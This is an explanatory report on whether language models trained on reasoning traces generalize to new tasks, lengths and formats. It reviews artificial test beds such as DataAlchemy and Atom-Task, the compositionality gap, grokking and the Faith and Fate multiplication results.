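# Whether models trained on chain-of-thought traces generalize to new tasks, lengths and formats

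## Training on reasoning traces and testing outside the training data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It can answer a multi-step question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers train models to produce traces either by having them imitate worked solutions or by having them write their own and rewarding them when the final answer is correct. In this report, "trace training" refers to both methods.

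Researchers disagree about how well the resulting skill generalizes beyond the training questions. They often test this by training a model on a small artificial task, changing one thing about the questions, and testing again. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on short letter puzzles. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on a new pairing of two familiar operations, and they concluded that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) used similar puzzles in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, where a model trained on problems with three or five steps reached about 90% accuracy on nine-step problems. Much of the difference comes from how each group trained its models and what it counted as a new question.

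### How a model learns from a trace, and how it then writes one

In the imitation form of trace training, each example is a single sequence: the question, then the trace, then the answer. Write *p* for the question and *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*_L for the tokens of the trace and answer together. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the sum

log P(*r*₁ | *p*) + log P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) + … + log P(*r*_L | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*_{L−1}).

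During training, the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, not from its own earlier predictions. If it predicts the fifth token incorrectly, it still receives the correct fifth token when it predicts the sixth. This method is called teacher forcing.

At test time, the model has no worked solution in its input. It generates the answer one token at a time, and each token it picks is added to the input for the next. This is called autoregressive or free-running generation. A wrong letter in the first step therefore becomes part of the input for the second. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls this mismatch between training and testing by its usual name, exposure bias, and describes the common concern that it causes errors to cascade.

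Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, express the worry about compounding errors as a formula. If the model errs on each token with probability ε, given a correct history, the probability that all L tokens are correct is about (1 − ε)^L. A model that is 99% accurate on each token (ε = 0.01) would therefore have an 86.6% chance of making at least one mistake in a 200-token solution.

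The formula assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's main point is that it sometimes does not. In their example, several paths run outward from the central node of a graph, and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. Under teacher forcing, nearly every token of the solution is easy to predict because the correct previous node is already in the input and only one edge leads on from it. The first node after the centre is hard because the model must choose the path that reaches the goal. Since it can predict the easy tokens without learning to make that choice, most of the training signal that could have taught it to do so is lost. Transformer and Mamba models, whose architectures are quite different, both failed on new graphs from the same distribution as the training graphs. The letter and symbol puzzles below avoid the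 problem because each step needs only the current string and the next operation. That makes them a poor test of planning, though a reasonable test of whether a model can chain steps.

Free-running generation is also less hopeless than the word "cascade" suggests. Until the first wrong token, the history that the model has written is identical to the correct one, so its accuracy under teacher forcing still applies. Liang and colleagues build their theory on this. The probability that a chain goes wrong anywhere is at most the sum, over its steps, of the probability of an error at that step given a correct history. Nine steps with a 1% error rate each cannot fail more than 9% of the time. In terms of training loss, their result reads

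final error ≤ (*Bk* / log 2) × (sum of the errors at the single steps),

where *k* is the number of tokens per step and *B* the largest loss that one token can incur. The log 2 has a simple origin: if the model's top choice is wrong, the right token had a probability of at most one half, and its loss was therefore at least log 2.

The bound requires the single-step errors to be small on the strings that the test chain passes through. A nine-step problem may be new as a whole but consist of steps the model was trained on thousands of times, while a two-step problem that looks almost like a training problem can include a step that nothing in training prepared the model for. The term "out of distribution" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

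After a first mistake, a model can do worse than (1 − ε)^L implies, because its error rate may rise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely when they remain in its input, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Gemma3 12B stayed correct for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns, which hid many of the old errors. Instructing models to check their own work did not fully fix the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describing earlier work on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, says that self-conditioning does not depend on model size and is absent when the models run in a "thinking" mode, which produces a trace before the reply. Self-conditioning matters for partial credit, but it matters little on a test that requires every token to be right, because the first mistake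 already fails the test.

### Three kinds of shift, and the case for artificial tasks

Test questions are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution when the experimenter has changed that source in a stated way. This report covers changes in task, length and format.

A task shift introduces operations, combinations of operations (compositions), or input symbols that were not in the training data. In a length shift, the operations are familiar, but the input is longer or shorter than in training, or the chain has more or fewer steps. A format shift changes how the question looks but is meant to keep the required reasoning the same.

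We can tell whether a task, length or format is new to a model only if we know what its training data contained. Nobody outside the company knows this for a commercial model, so when one is tested on school mathematics, the test question or a near copy may have been in the training text. Zhao and colleagues give this leakage as one reason for using artificial tasks. Another reason is that harder real problems are usually also longer and worded differently. With an artificial task, a short program can generate as many questions as the experimenter wants, compute the correct trace for each, and vary one feature at a time.

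A network trained from scratch starts from random weights, so whatever it can do at the end came from data that the experimenter chose. The drawback is that the model has never seen anything except, say, four-letter strings, and Zhao and colleagues concede that their letters may not capture the ambiguity and variety of natural language. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about large models from models like these. Supervised fine-tuning instead continues the training of an existing model on given outputs. That model is more realistic, but most of its earlier training data is unknown.

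### DataAlchemy: two operations on letters

Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University published the study in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They named their test bed DataAlchemy. Each question in it is a string of two to six capital letters followed by one or more operation tokens. There are 676 possible two-letter strings and 308,915,776 possible six-letter strings.

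Most of the experiments use two operations. F1 is ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. F2 is a cyclic shift, which moves the first letter to the end and every other letter one place to the left. An appendix adds F3, which reverses the string.

In one example, the string is APPL and the instruction is F1, F2. F1 changes A to N, each P to C, and L to Y, giving NCCY. F2 then moves the N to the end, giving CCYN. The training sequence consists of the question "A P P L F1 F2", a marker that opens the trace, the trace "N C C Y F2", a marker that opens the answer, and the answer "C C Y N". The trace contains the intermediate string and the operation still to be done. At test time, the sequence ends at the marker that opens the trace, and the model has to write the rest.

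The table applies Zhao and colleagues' templates to a hypothetical model trained only on four-letter strings with F1 followed by F2.

| Test | Question | Correct intermediate strings | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | APPL, F1, F2 | NCCY | CCYN |
| Task shift: new composition | APPL, F1, F1 | NCCY | APPL |
| Task shift: letter absent from training | APPY, F1, F2 | NCCL | CCLN |
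| Length shift: longer string | APPLE, F1, F2 | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Length shift: fewer steps | APPL, F2 | none | PPLA |
| Length shift: more steps | APPL, F1, F2, F1 | NCCY, CCYN | PPLA |
| Format shift: letter deleted | APL, F1, F2 | NCY | CYN |
| Format shift: noise token inserted | A P (noise) P L, F1, F2 | not given in the templates | not given in the templates |

Another kind of format shift replaces a letter with a noise token instead of inserting one, and a hybrid mixes insertion, deletion and replacement. The noise can fall on the letters, the operation tokens or the rest of the prompt. The deletion row shows that the headings are hard to keep apart, since deleting a letter also shortens the string.

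Zhao and colleagues grade their task shifts by severity. In the mildest, which they call composition, the model trains on three of the four ordered pairs that F1 and F2 can form and is tested on the fourth. In the middle grade, it trains only on (F1, F1) and is tested on (F1, F2), so one of the two operations is new. In the most severe, it trains only on (F1, F1) and is tested on (F2, F2). The last two settings are very narrow because every training question ends in the same two operation tokens. A model that ignores those tokens fits the training data exactly as well as one that uses them.

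They also offer a theorem to connect the size of a shift to the size of the error. Its measure of distance, Δ, is the total variation distance between the training source and the test source: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of questions and solutions. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with nothing in common. With *n* training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

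test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*),

where *B* is again the largest possible loss, this time for a whole solution. This is a ceiling, and for the experiments in question it sits too high to be informative. A model that trains only on F1, F2 and faces only F1, F1 has Δ = 1, exactly as it would if the test were in another alphabet. The ceiling is then at least 2*B*, twice the worst loss that can occur. The theorem allows for failure under any of these shifts without predicting it, and the case has to rest on the experiments.

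Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch using the standard GPT and LLaMA designs, with sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Each model made ten passes over its training data, and the published results are averages of three runs. To check that the findings did not depend on small networks, the group also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the same kind of puzzle, after confirming that such models answered it at random. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or about three million sequences in total.

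### Atom-Task: five operations and a pretrained model

Liang and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Singapore Management University, built Atom-Task around strings made from six Greek letters. It has five operations. Reverse reverses the order of the letters. Substitute swaps the letters in fixed pairs, α with β, γ with δ and ε with ω. Duplicate writes every letter twice, Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats, and Rotate moves the first letter to the end, as F2 does.

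Starting from αβγ, the chain Duplicate, Reverse, Substitute gives ααββγγ, then γγββαα, then δδααββ. Each step has a line in the trace that gives the operations still to be done, the current string, the new string, and the operations that then remain. Every line therefore holds everything the next step needs, which Liang and colleagues call the state. Duplicate and Deduplicate also make the strings grow and shrink during a chain, whereas F1 and F2 never change a string's length.

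These experiments used only Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Text about reversing lists or removing duplicates is common, so Qwen3-4B's pretraining data very likely included these operations. The fine-tuning was also light, with three passes over at most 5,000 examples, or about 15,000 sequences, compared with three million in the other test bed.

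There are four kinds of training set. The first has 5,000 one-step problems, and the second has 1,666 three-step problems. The third has 833 three-step and 500 five-step problems. Each of its five-step chains uses at most two different operations, so long chains that mix more operations remain new to the model. The fourth kind tests composition directly. It has 4,000 one-step, 600 three-step and 400 five-step problems, and in each of its five versions one operation appears only in the one-step problems. When that operation is Reverse, for example, the model must combine Reverse with other operations at test time after seeing it only alone in training.

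Because a model learns more from a long problem than from a short one, Liang and colleagues equalized the number of single steps instead of the number of problems. The three-step set has 1,666 × 3 = 4,998 steps and the mixed set has 833 × 3 + 500 × 5 = 4,999, both close to the 5,000 in the one-step set. The fourth kind of set has 4,000 + 1,800 + 2,000 = 7,800 steps. Its five versions are comparable with one another, but a comparison with the other three sets has to account for about 56% more training steps.

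Atom-Task tests each model on 500 unseen problems at each of four lengths: three, five, seven and nine steps. For a model trained on three-step problems, the last three are a length shift. Atom-Task has no counterpart to DataAlchemy's format tests. Its standard test prompt also seems to have included a worked example, which is help that DataAlchemy does not give. The main results for three-step training are identical to those that Liang and colleagues list elsewhere for prompts with one worked example.

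### What counts as correct, and compared with what

The usual measure is exact match, the share of outputs that agree with the correct one in every token, so CCYA in place of CCYN scores zero, the same as gibberish. Zhao and colleagues also use two softer measures, edit distance and BLEU. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct string. BLEU, a machine translation score, increases with the runs of tokens the two strings share and reaches 1 for a perfect copy. Both measures give partial credit for near misses, but a model can get some credit on both by leaving most of the letters where they were.

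Zhao and colleagues apply each measure separately to the trace, the answer, and the full chain of trace plus answer, because a model can get the trace wrong and the answer right, or the reverse. In the APPL example, applying F2 before F1 changes the intermediate string from NCCY to PPLA, but the answer is still CCYN, because moving the letters and replacing them gives the same result in either order. A model trained on F1, F2 and tested on F2, F1 can therefore repeat its old trace, which is now wrong, and still get every answer right. Zhao and colleagues observed this, and in other tests they found perfect traces with wrong answers. If they had scored only the answers in the first case or only the traces in the second, the model would have appeared to succeed completely.

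A model can also be right by luck, because F1 and F2 give the same output for some strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the correct answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, so an accuracy of 0.01% is hard to distinguish from no skill.

Liang and colleagues report one accuracy figure per test, without scoring the trace and the answer separately. Their 90% and the 0.01% reported by Zhao and colleagues come from different measures as well as different tasks. However, the difference in measures cannot explain most of the gap, because in the 0.01% case accuracy was no higher when only the answers were scored than when the full chains were scored.

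Even a well-chosen score is hard to interpret without a control. If a trace-trained model gets 30% on a shifted test, the traces may have raised its score from 5%, lowered it from 60%, or made no difference because the test is too hard for any model of its size. To tell which, the same network must be trained on the same questions and answers without traces. Such controls show that a fall in accuracy under shift is not specific to trace training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran them on several multi-step tasks in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* and found that models trained only on question–answer pairs do well in distribution but very poorly outside it. In the 2025 preprint, the averages over four tasks are about 80% and 10%.

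Zhao and colleagues report no control of this kind. Their experiments can show that trace-trained models fail under a given shift, but not that the traces cause the failure, or even that the same models would have done better without them.

Liang and colleagues do include such a control, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to give only the final string, and it scores far below the trace-trained model at every length. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the two models train on equal numbers of single steps but the control doesn't see the intermediate ones. From a three-step problem, the trace-trained model learns three correct strings and the control learns one, so part of the trace-trained model's advantage may come from having more correct output to imitate.

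## The compositionality gap and what writing the steps changes

A language model can answer a question incorrectly even when it has learned every fact the question depends on. For example, it may have learned that Mount Rainier National Park is in the United States and that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., but give a wrong answer when asked for the capital of the country where the park is. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and each fact is a hop.

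The compositionality gap measures how often such failures occur. Let *N* be the number of questions for which the model answers every hop correctly when asked about each one separately. Let *C* be the number of those for which it also answers the full question correctly. Then

compositionality gap = (*N* − *C*) / *N*.

Suppose a test has 100 two-hop questions and a model answers both hops correctly for 60 of them. If it gets the full question right in 36 of those 60 cases, the gap is 24/60, or 40%. The calculation leaves out the other 40 questions because the model could get them wrong just by missing a fact. A model that learns more facts will usually answer more questions correctly, but its gap may not shrink.

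### Measurements of the gap

Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall separately. The gap was considerable and did not shrink in larger models, according to the summary in Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). Press and colleagues also proposed self-ask, a prompting method in which the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before answering the original one. For the park question, the model would first ask itself which country the park is in. Self-ask changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, so results from it don't show what a model learns from trace training.

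*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models and a wider range of tasks. Its 18 tasks include factual recall, arithmetic, translation and string editing. In one, the model must give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Each prompt contained ten examples showing only the input and the final answer, which led ordinary models to reply without intermediate steps.

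The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a gap of between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family. Unlike in the GPT-3 results, the gap shrank as models grew, but with diminishing returns. The instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

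Models that write a reasoning trace before they reply had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair differ in more than their use of traces, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that the cause of o4-mini's improvement is hard to identify because the model is proprietary. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

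The gap is also an imperfect measure of composition. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that it mixes failures to combine facts with unstable recall of those facts. Suppose a model recalls any given fact on 90% of attempts, with errors that vary between attempts. Even if it combines facts perfectly, it will recall both facts in only 81% of two-hop questions (0.9 × 0.9), so it will appear to have a 19% gap. When the paper required stable recall of the single facts, fewer than five cases remained at any number of hops for base models (models with only their initial training on text). Missing or unstable knowledge could explain most of these models' wrong answers, although the paper also finds that stable knowledge does not guarantee a correct combination.

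A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model worked through the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 correctly gave the Spanish opposite of a word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear. The model may have learned a direct association between film and year. The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, but a later intervention on the internal states supported the same distinction.

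### Why two facts are hard to combine in a single pass

Wang and colleagues give the example of asking when Barack's wife was born. The answer depends on two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. A model that answers directly has to look up both while predicting one token. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. The lower layers can find Michelle from "Barack" and "wife". The upper layers must then find the birth year from an internal representation of Michelle, whose name isn't in the question.

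This second lookup is the difficult one. When the model learned Michelle's birth year as a single fact, her name was in the input, so the lower layers could retrieve the year. By the time the model has identified Michelle from the question, those layers have already run. To answer in one pass, it needs another copy of the fact in its upper layers.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch without traces. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities with 200 types of relation. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The models trained on all of these facts, but the two-fact training questions used only 95% of them. The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts from that 95%, and the out-of-distribution test combined two facts from the remaining 5%. The models had therefore seen both facts behind every out-of-distribution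 question in training, but had never seen either in a two-fact question.

After about 14,000 training steps, the 8-layer model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but scored at most 9.2% on the in-distribution test. Training it for about 50 times as long brought that score close to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorization to generalization grokking. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

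To learn how the trained model produced its answers, Wang and colleagues then replaced single internal states with states from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the layers below the fifth identified the connecting entity, or bridge, and the layers above it identified the final answer. Training pushed the model to copy a fact into the upper layers only if the fact was the second hop of some training question, and the reserved facts never were.

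A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for instance by age. Comparison requires two facts too, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. The models did generalize to reserved facts on this task, so their difficulty with composition came from having to use one retrieved fact to find another.

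*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reserved facts in each hop separately. The models eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was reserved, but stayed near chance whenever the second was. We would expect this if the obstacle were the missing copy in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues also made the network's top four layers share weights with its bottom four, so that the second lookup could use the same stored facts as the first. The modified model generalized to every combination of ordinary and reserved facts, still without writing out any steps.

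Making an ordinary model larger does not have the same effect. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) fine-tuned models on one-hop and two-hop questions about people. When tested on held-out people, GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) scored 94% on one-hop questions and 1% on two-hop questions. The paper reports the same pattern at other model sizes and attributes it to what the models encountered in pretraining.

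### Writing the connecting fact

A trace avoids the need for a second copy. Once the model has written "Michelle", the name becomes part of its input, and the model starts again from the bottom layer to predict the next token. It can then look up her birth year where that fact is already stored. Writing the name splits the two-fact problem into separate lookups, with the text serving as memory between them.

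*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the same kind of artificial facts and the same 95% to 5% split. Given a first entity and two relations, the model had to write the bridge and then the final entity. An 8-layer model reached near-perfect in-distribution accuracy within about 4,000 steps. A 2-layer model scored 100.0% in distribution and 99.4% out of distribution after 20,000 steps, averaged over three runs. Training without traces led to the same failure that Wang and colleagues found.

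The table shows the results by whether each fact had appeared in two-fact training questions.

| First fact used in training questions | Second fact used in training questions | Without traces | With traces, two-layer model (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Near 100% after very long training (Wang and colleagues) | 100.0% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training (Zhang and colleagues) | No result |
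| Yes | No | Near chance (Zhang and colleagues) | No result |
| No | No | 0% after 2 million steps (Wang and colleagues) | 99.4% |

To reach 99.4%, the model did have to transfer the reserved facts from one word order to another. In a single-fact question, the entity comes before the relation, as in "Michelle, born in". In the traced version, both relations come first and the bridge follows them, so the model sees "born in" before "Michelle". It had learned the reserved facts only in the first order, but had practised the second with other facts.

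The test is also less demanding because most of its sequences of relations probably appear in training. Yao and colleagues describe their out-of-distribution questions as entirely new combinations of relations, but the procedure they give splits up facts, not relations. The main setting has 7.2 two-fact training questions for each of the 38,000 ordinary facts, about 274,000 in total, and 200 relations make 40,000 possible ordered pairs. If the split is random, each pair occurs in training almost seven times on average, so very few pairs can be new. The model has seen "wife" followed by "born in" many times, though never for the couple in the test question. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, withheld an entire ordered pair of operations. The 99.4% therefore shows that a model can apply a familiar sequence of steps to facts it has learned only separately, but not that it can carry out an unfamiliar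 sequence.

After training on one-fact and two-fact questions, this model could not directly answer three-fact questions. When Yao and colleagues split each three-fact question into two overlapping two-fact questions, the model generalized well, so it could perform the individual lookups but had not learned to continue the chain. Adding three-fact questions to the training data raised accuracy above 90% on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions of that length.

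Wrong bridges in the training traces reduce out-of-distribution accuracy more than wrong final answers do, because the second lookup starts from whatever entity the model has written as the bridge. When 5% of the traces named a wrong bridge but ended with the right answer, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 51.3%. When 5% had the right bridge but a wrong final answer, accuracy was still 97.8%.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares training with and without traces on several related tasks. On a more complex version of a sorting task, trace-trained models reached 92% out of distribution, while models trained to answer directly reached 18%. On another task, neither kind of model generalized, even when the researchers tried several trace formats. Writing out the steps does not help a model that cannot learn them in a way that generalizes.

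Traces also help pretrained models, although the evidence is less controlled. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its accuracy was 33.1% before fine-tuning, 22.8% after training on final answers alone, and 74.0% after training on worked solutions. The training set includes rewritten GSM8K training problems, so the test mainly covers familiar kinds of question and doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond them.

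### *Faith and Fate*: worked steps on larger problems

The best-known early evidence against such generalization comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions, which it called scratchpads, to three kinds of problem. Two were long multiplication and a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person owns or likes. The third was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. From the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, for example, the best choice is 3 and 5.

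Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on traces for multiplication problems ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by two, puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes, and lists of up to five numbers. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of these sizes and failed on larger ones. They also tested whether much longer training would produce grokking in multiplication. They spent $40,000 on 40 passes over the traced examples and saw no improvement on larger problems.

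These failures are consistent with the near-perfect two-fact result, where every test chain was as long as the training chains and the model had practised every lookup. A larger multiplication uses the same one-digit products, but it requires more of them, a longer trace, and sums of longer numbers. The model must also find digits at positions it never had to use in training. The tests in *Faith and Fate* combine these changes, so they show that the learned procedure did not extend to larger problems, but they don't show which change caused the failure.

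Dziri and colleagues proposed that models solve such problems by matching fragments of solutions seen in training. They represented each solution as a graph linking each intermediate result to the results it depends on. To solve 49 × 7, the solver multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 4 by 7 and adds 6 to get 34. The same steps are a fragment of the solution to 249 × 7. For multiplication and the number lists, they counted how often the fragments of each test solution had appeared in training. Fragments from correctly solved problems had appeared significantly more often than those from incorrectly solved ones.

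This correlation is compatible with fragment matching, but we would also expect it from a model that has learned the rules imperfectly, because such a model would make fewer mistakes on calculations it had practised more often. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need to vary how often particular fragments occur while keeping problem size and difficulty fixed. Dziri and colleagues could not look for either mechanism directly because they had no access to GPT-3's internal states.

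Dziri and colleagues also checked the individual steps of the models' solutions and found that errors carried over from an earlier step usually outnumbered new miscalculations. They concluded that the models could perform single operations but could not combine them into a correct whole. However, one mistake near the start of a long multiplication can make many later results wrong even if the model carries out every later step correctly. The count would therefore look much the same for a model that combined steps well but occasionally miscalculated.

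Their finding on correct answers is harder to reconcile with a learned procedure. When GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps, so those answers did not simply follow from the trace. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorized many products during pretraining, where the numbers and their product would have appeared more often than the intermediate work. If so, even the few successes on larger problems overstate what the model learned from training on traces.

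*Faith and Fate* also extends the formula for compounding errors to allow for lucky recoveries. If ε is now the error rate per step and *c* is the highest probability of returning to a correct result by chance after a mistake, the probability *s*_n that the result after *n* steps is correct satisfies

*s*_n ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) × *s*_{n−1} + *c*.

If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, this ceiling is about 61% after 50 steps and approaches *c*/(*c* + ε), or about 9%, as the chain grows. The formula does not determine how small training can make ε. With an error rate of 0.01% and the same chance of recovery, the ceiling after 50 steps would be above 99%.

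## New combinations of operations, new operations and new symbols

The larger problems in *Faith and Fate* had longer traces, bigger numbers and new combinations of steps all at once. Artificial tasks let experimenters change the combination of operations by itself, but the results conflict. DataAlchemy models almost never solved a new combination, while models trained on Atom-Task usually did.

### Four degrees of novelty in DataAlchemy

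Zhao and colleagues tested two-operation questions under four conditions and scored the full chain.

| What is new in the test | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Exact match | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1, F1 | F1, F1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| The combination | F1, F2; F2, F1; F2, F2 | F1, F1 | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| One operation | F1, F1 | F1, F2 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
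| Both operations | F1, F1 | F2, F2 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The 0% scores for new operations are unsurprising. If a model is trained only on F1 followed by F1, its training data never includes the token F2, so nothing in the data shows that F2 stands for a shift. A person with the same examples could not work it out either. This training set is also very easy to fit, because applying ROT-13 twice returns the original letters, so the correct answer is always the string in the question.

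In the condition that scored 0.01%, the model had practised both operations, each in first and in second place, and only the pair was new. The result hardly depended on the size or design of the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Instruct also scored 0.01% on new combinations, and LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52%. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs and 0% when an operation was new.

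Zhao and colleagues also propose a formula for the novelty of a question:

score = α × (letters new to their position) + β × (new operations) + γ × (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0),

where α, β and γ are positive weights. The four conditions in the table score 0, γ, β + γ and 2β + γ. A theorem then states that above some threshold τ, the probability of a correct chain is at most exp(−κ(score − τ)), so it falls exponentially as novelty increases.

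The proof assumes that each new item multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one, which already implies an exponential decline. It also sets the threshold τ to (log π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar questions. Since a probability cannot exceed one, τ cannot be positive, so there is no range of mild novelty below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues do not estimate the weights, so the formula doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses on a new combination. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from a few percentage points to nearly all of the model's accuracy.

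### Correct traces followed by wrong answers

On the new combination, Zhao and colleagues found that 100% of the traces were correct but only 0.01% of the answers were. Given APPL and the instruction F1, F1, the model writes the correct intermediate string, NCCY, but not the correct answer, APPL. Zhao and colleagues explain that it copies the solution for the most similar pair of operations in training, F1, F2, where the intermediate string is also NCCY but the answer is CCYN. They take this as evidence that the model reproduces patterns instead of following the instruction.

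The training data also allow another description of the failure, which Zhao and colleagues do not discuss and which is an inference from their design and published scores. The three training pairs fit the intended rule of applying the first operation and then the second. They fit equally well with a shortcut that applies both F1 and F2 to the original string if F1 appears anywhere in the question, and otherwise shifts twice.

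| Question | Use | Correct answer | Answer under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPL, F1, F2 | Training | CCYN | CCYN |
| APPL, F2, F1 | Training | CCYN | CCYN |
| APPL, F2, F2 | Training | PLAP | PLAP |
| APPL, F1, F1 | Test | APPL | CCYN |

The shortcut works in training because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. An even simpler rule, "after F1, always shift", would also work, since F2 follows F1 in every training question that begins with F1. Both rules give CCYN on the test question, so accuracy scores cannot show which rule a model has learned, if either.

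The shortcut does predict how often the model should be right by accident. The model's answer to an F1, F1 question is correct only if applying F1 and then F2 returns the original string. Since F1 undoes itself, this happens only for the 26 four-letter strings on which F1 and F2 agree, such as ANAN. These make up about 0.006% of all four-letter strings, which rounds to the reported 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the few correct answers to strings like ANAN. Their appendix text gives the share as 0.1% at one point, but their tables give 0.01%.

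The calculation depends on string length. The appendix examples for these tests all have four letters, and the scores fit no other length that Zhao and colleagues used. The shortcut would be right on 3.8% of two-letter strings, no three- or five-letter strings, and less than 0.00001% of six-letter strings. The prediction also holds when F2, F2 is the missing pair. The corresponding shortcut is right on the same 26 strings, and the reported accuracy is again 0.01%.

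A model that has perfectly learned the wrong rule could therefore score near zero. The intended rule, carrying out each written step, also fit the training data, which show F1 applied to the original string in F1, F2 questions and to an intermediate string in F2, F1 questions. A model that followed this rule would have solved F1, F1, but writing traces did not lead these models to learn it.

This also explains why the bound that Liang and colleagues derive offers no reassurance here. The bound in its basic form requires small errors at the single steps of the test chain. When the training steps come from a different source, they add a term for each step:

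final error ≤ (*Bk* / log 2) × (sum of training errors + sampling terms + sum of disc_i).

Here disc_i is the largest difference, for any model in the class under study, between error on the test version of step *i* and error on the training version. The original question remains in the input at every step, so the second step of an F1, F1 problem is a new input even though the string and the next operation are familiar. A model that follows the shortcut makes no errors on the training steps but gets almost every final test step wrong, so the extra term is about as large as it can be.

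### A third operation that does not commute

Zhao and colleagues added F3, which reverses the string, because the result of applying F2 and F3 depends on their order. They trained new models on pairs of F2 and F3. Accuracy on new combinations stayed low, and they concluded that the earlier answers had been correct because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order.

| Training pairs | Test pair | Correct traces | Correct answers | Correct full chains |
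|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2, F3; F3, F2; F3, F3 | F2, F2 | 6.66% | 10.25% | 6.66% |
| F2, F3; F3, F2; F2, F2 | F3, F3 | 100% | 9.19% | 9.19% |
| F2, F3 | F3, F2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F3, F2 | F2, F3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom two rows test very little, because a model that trains on one pair can fit its training data without using the operation tokens. The first row shows more about what the model did. In its training data, F3 always follows F2. A model that had learned this pattern would treat F2, F2 as F2, F3. On APPL it would shift to get PPLA, then reverse to get ALPP, but the correct answer is PLAP.

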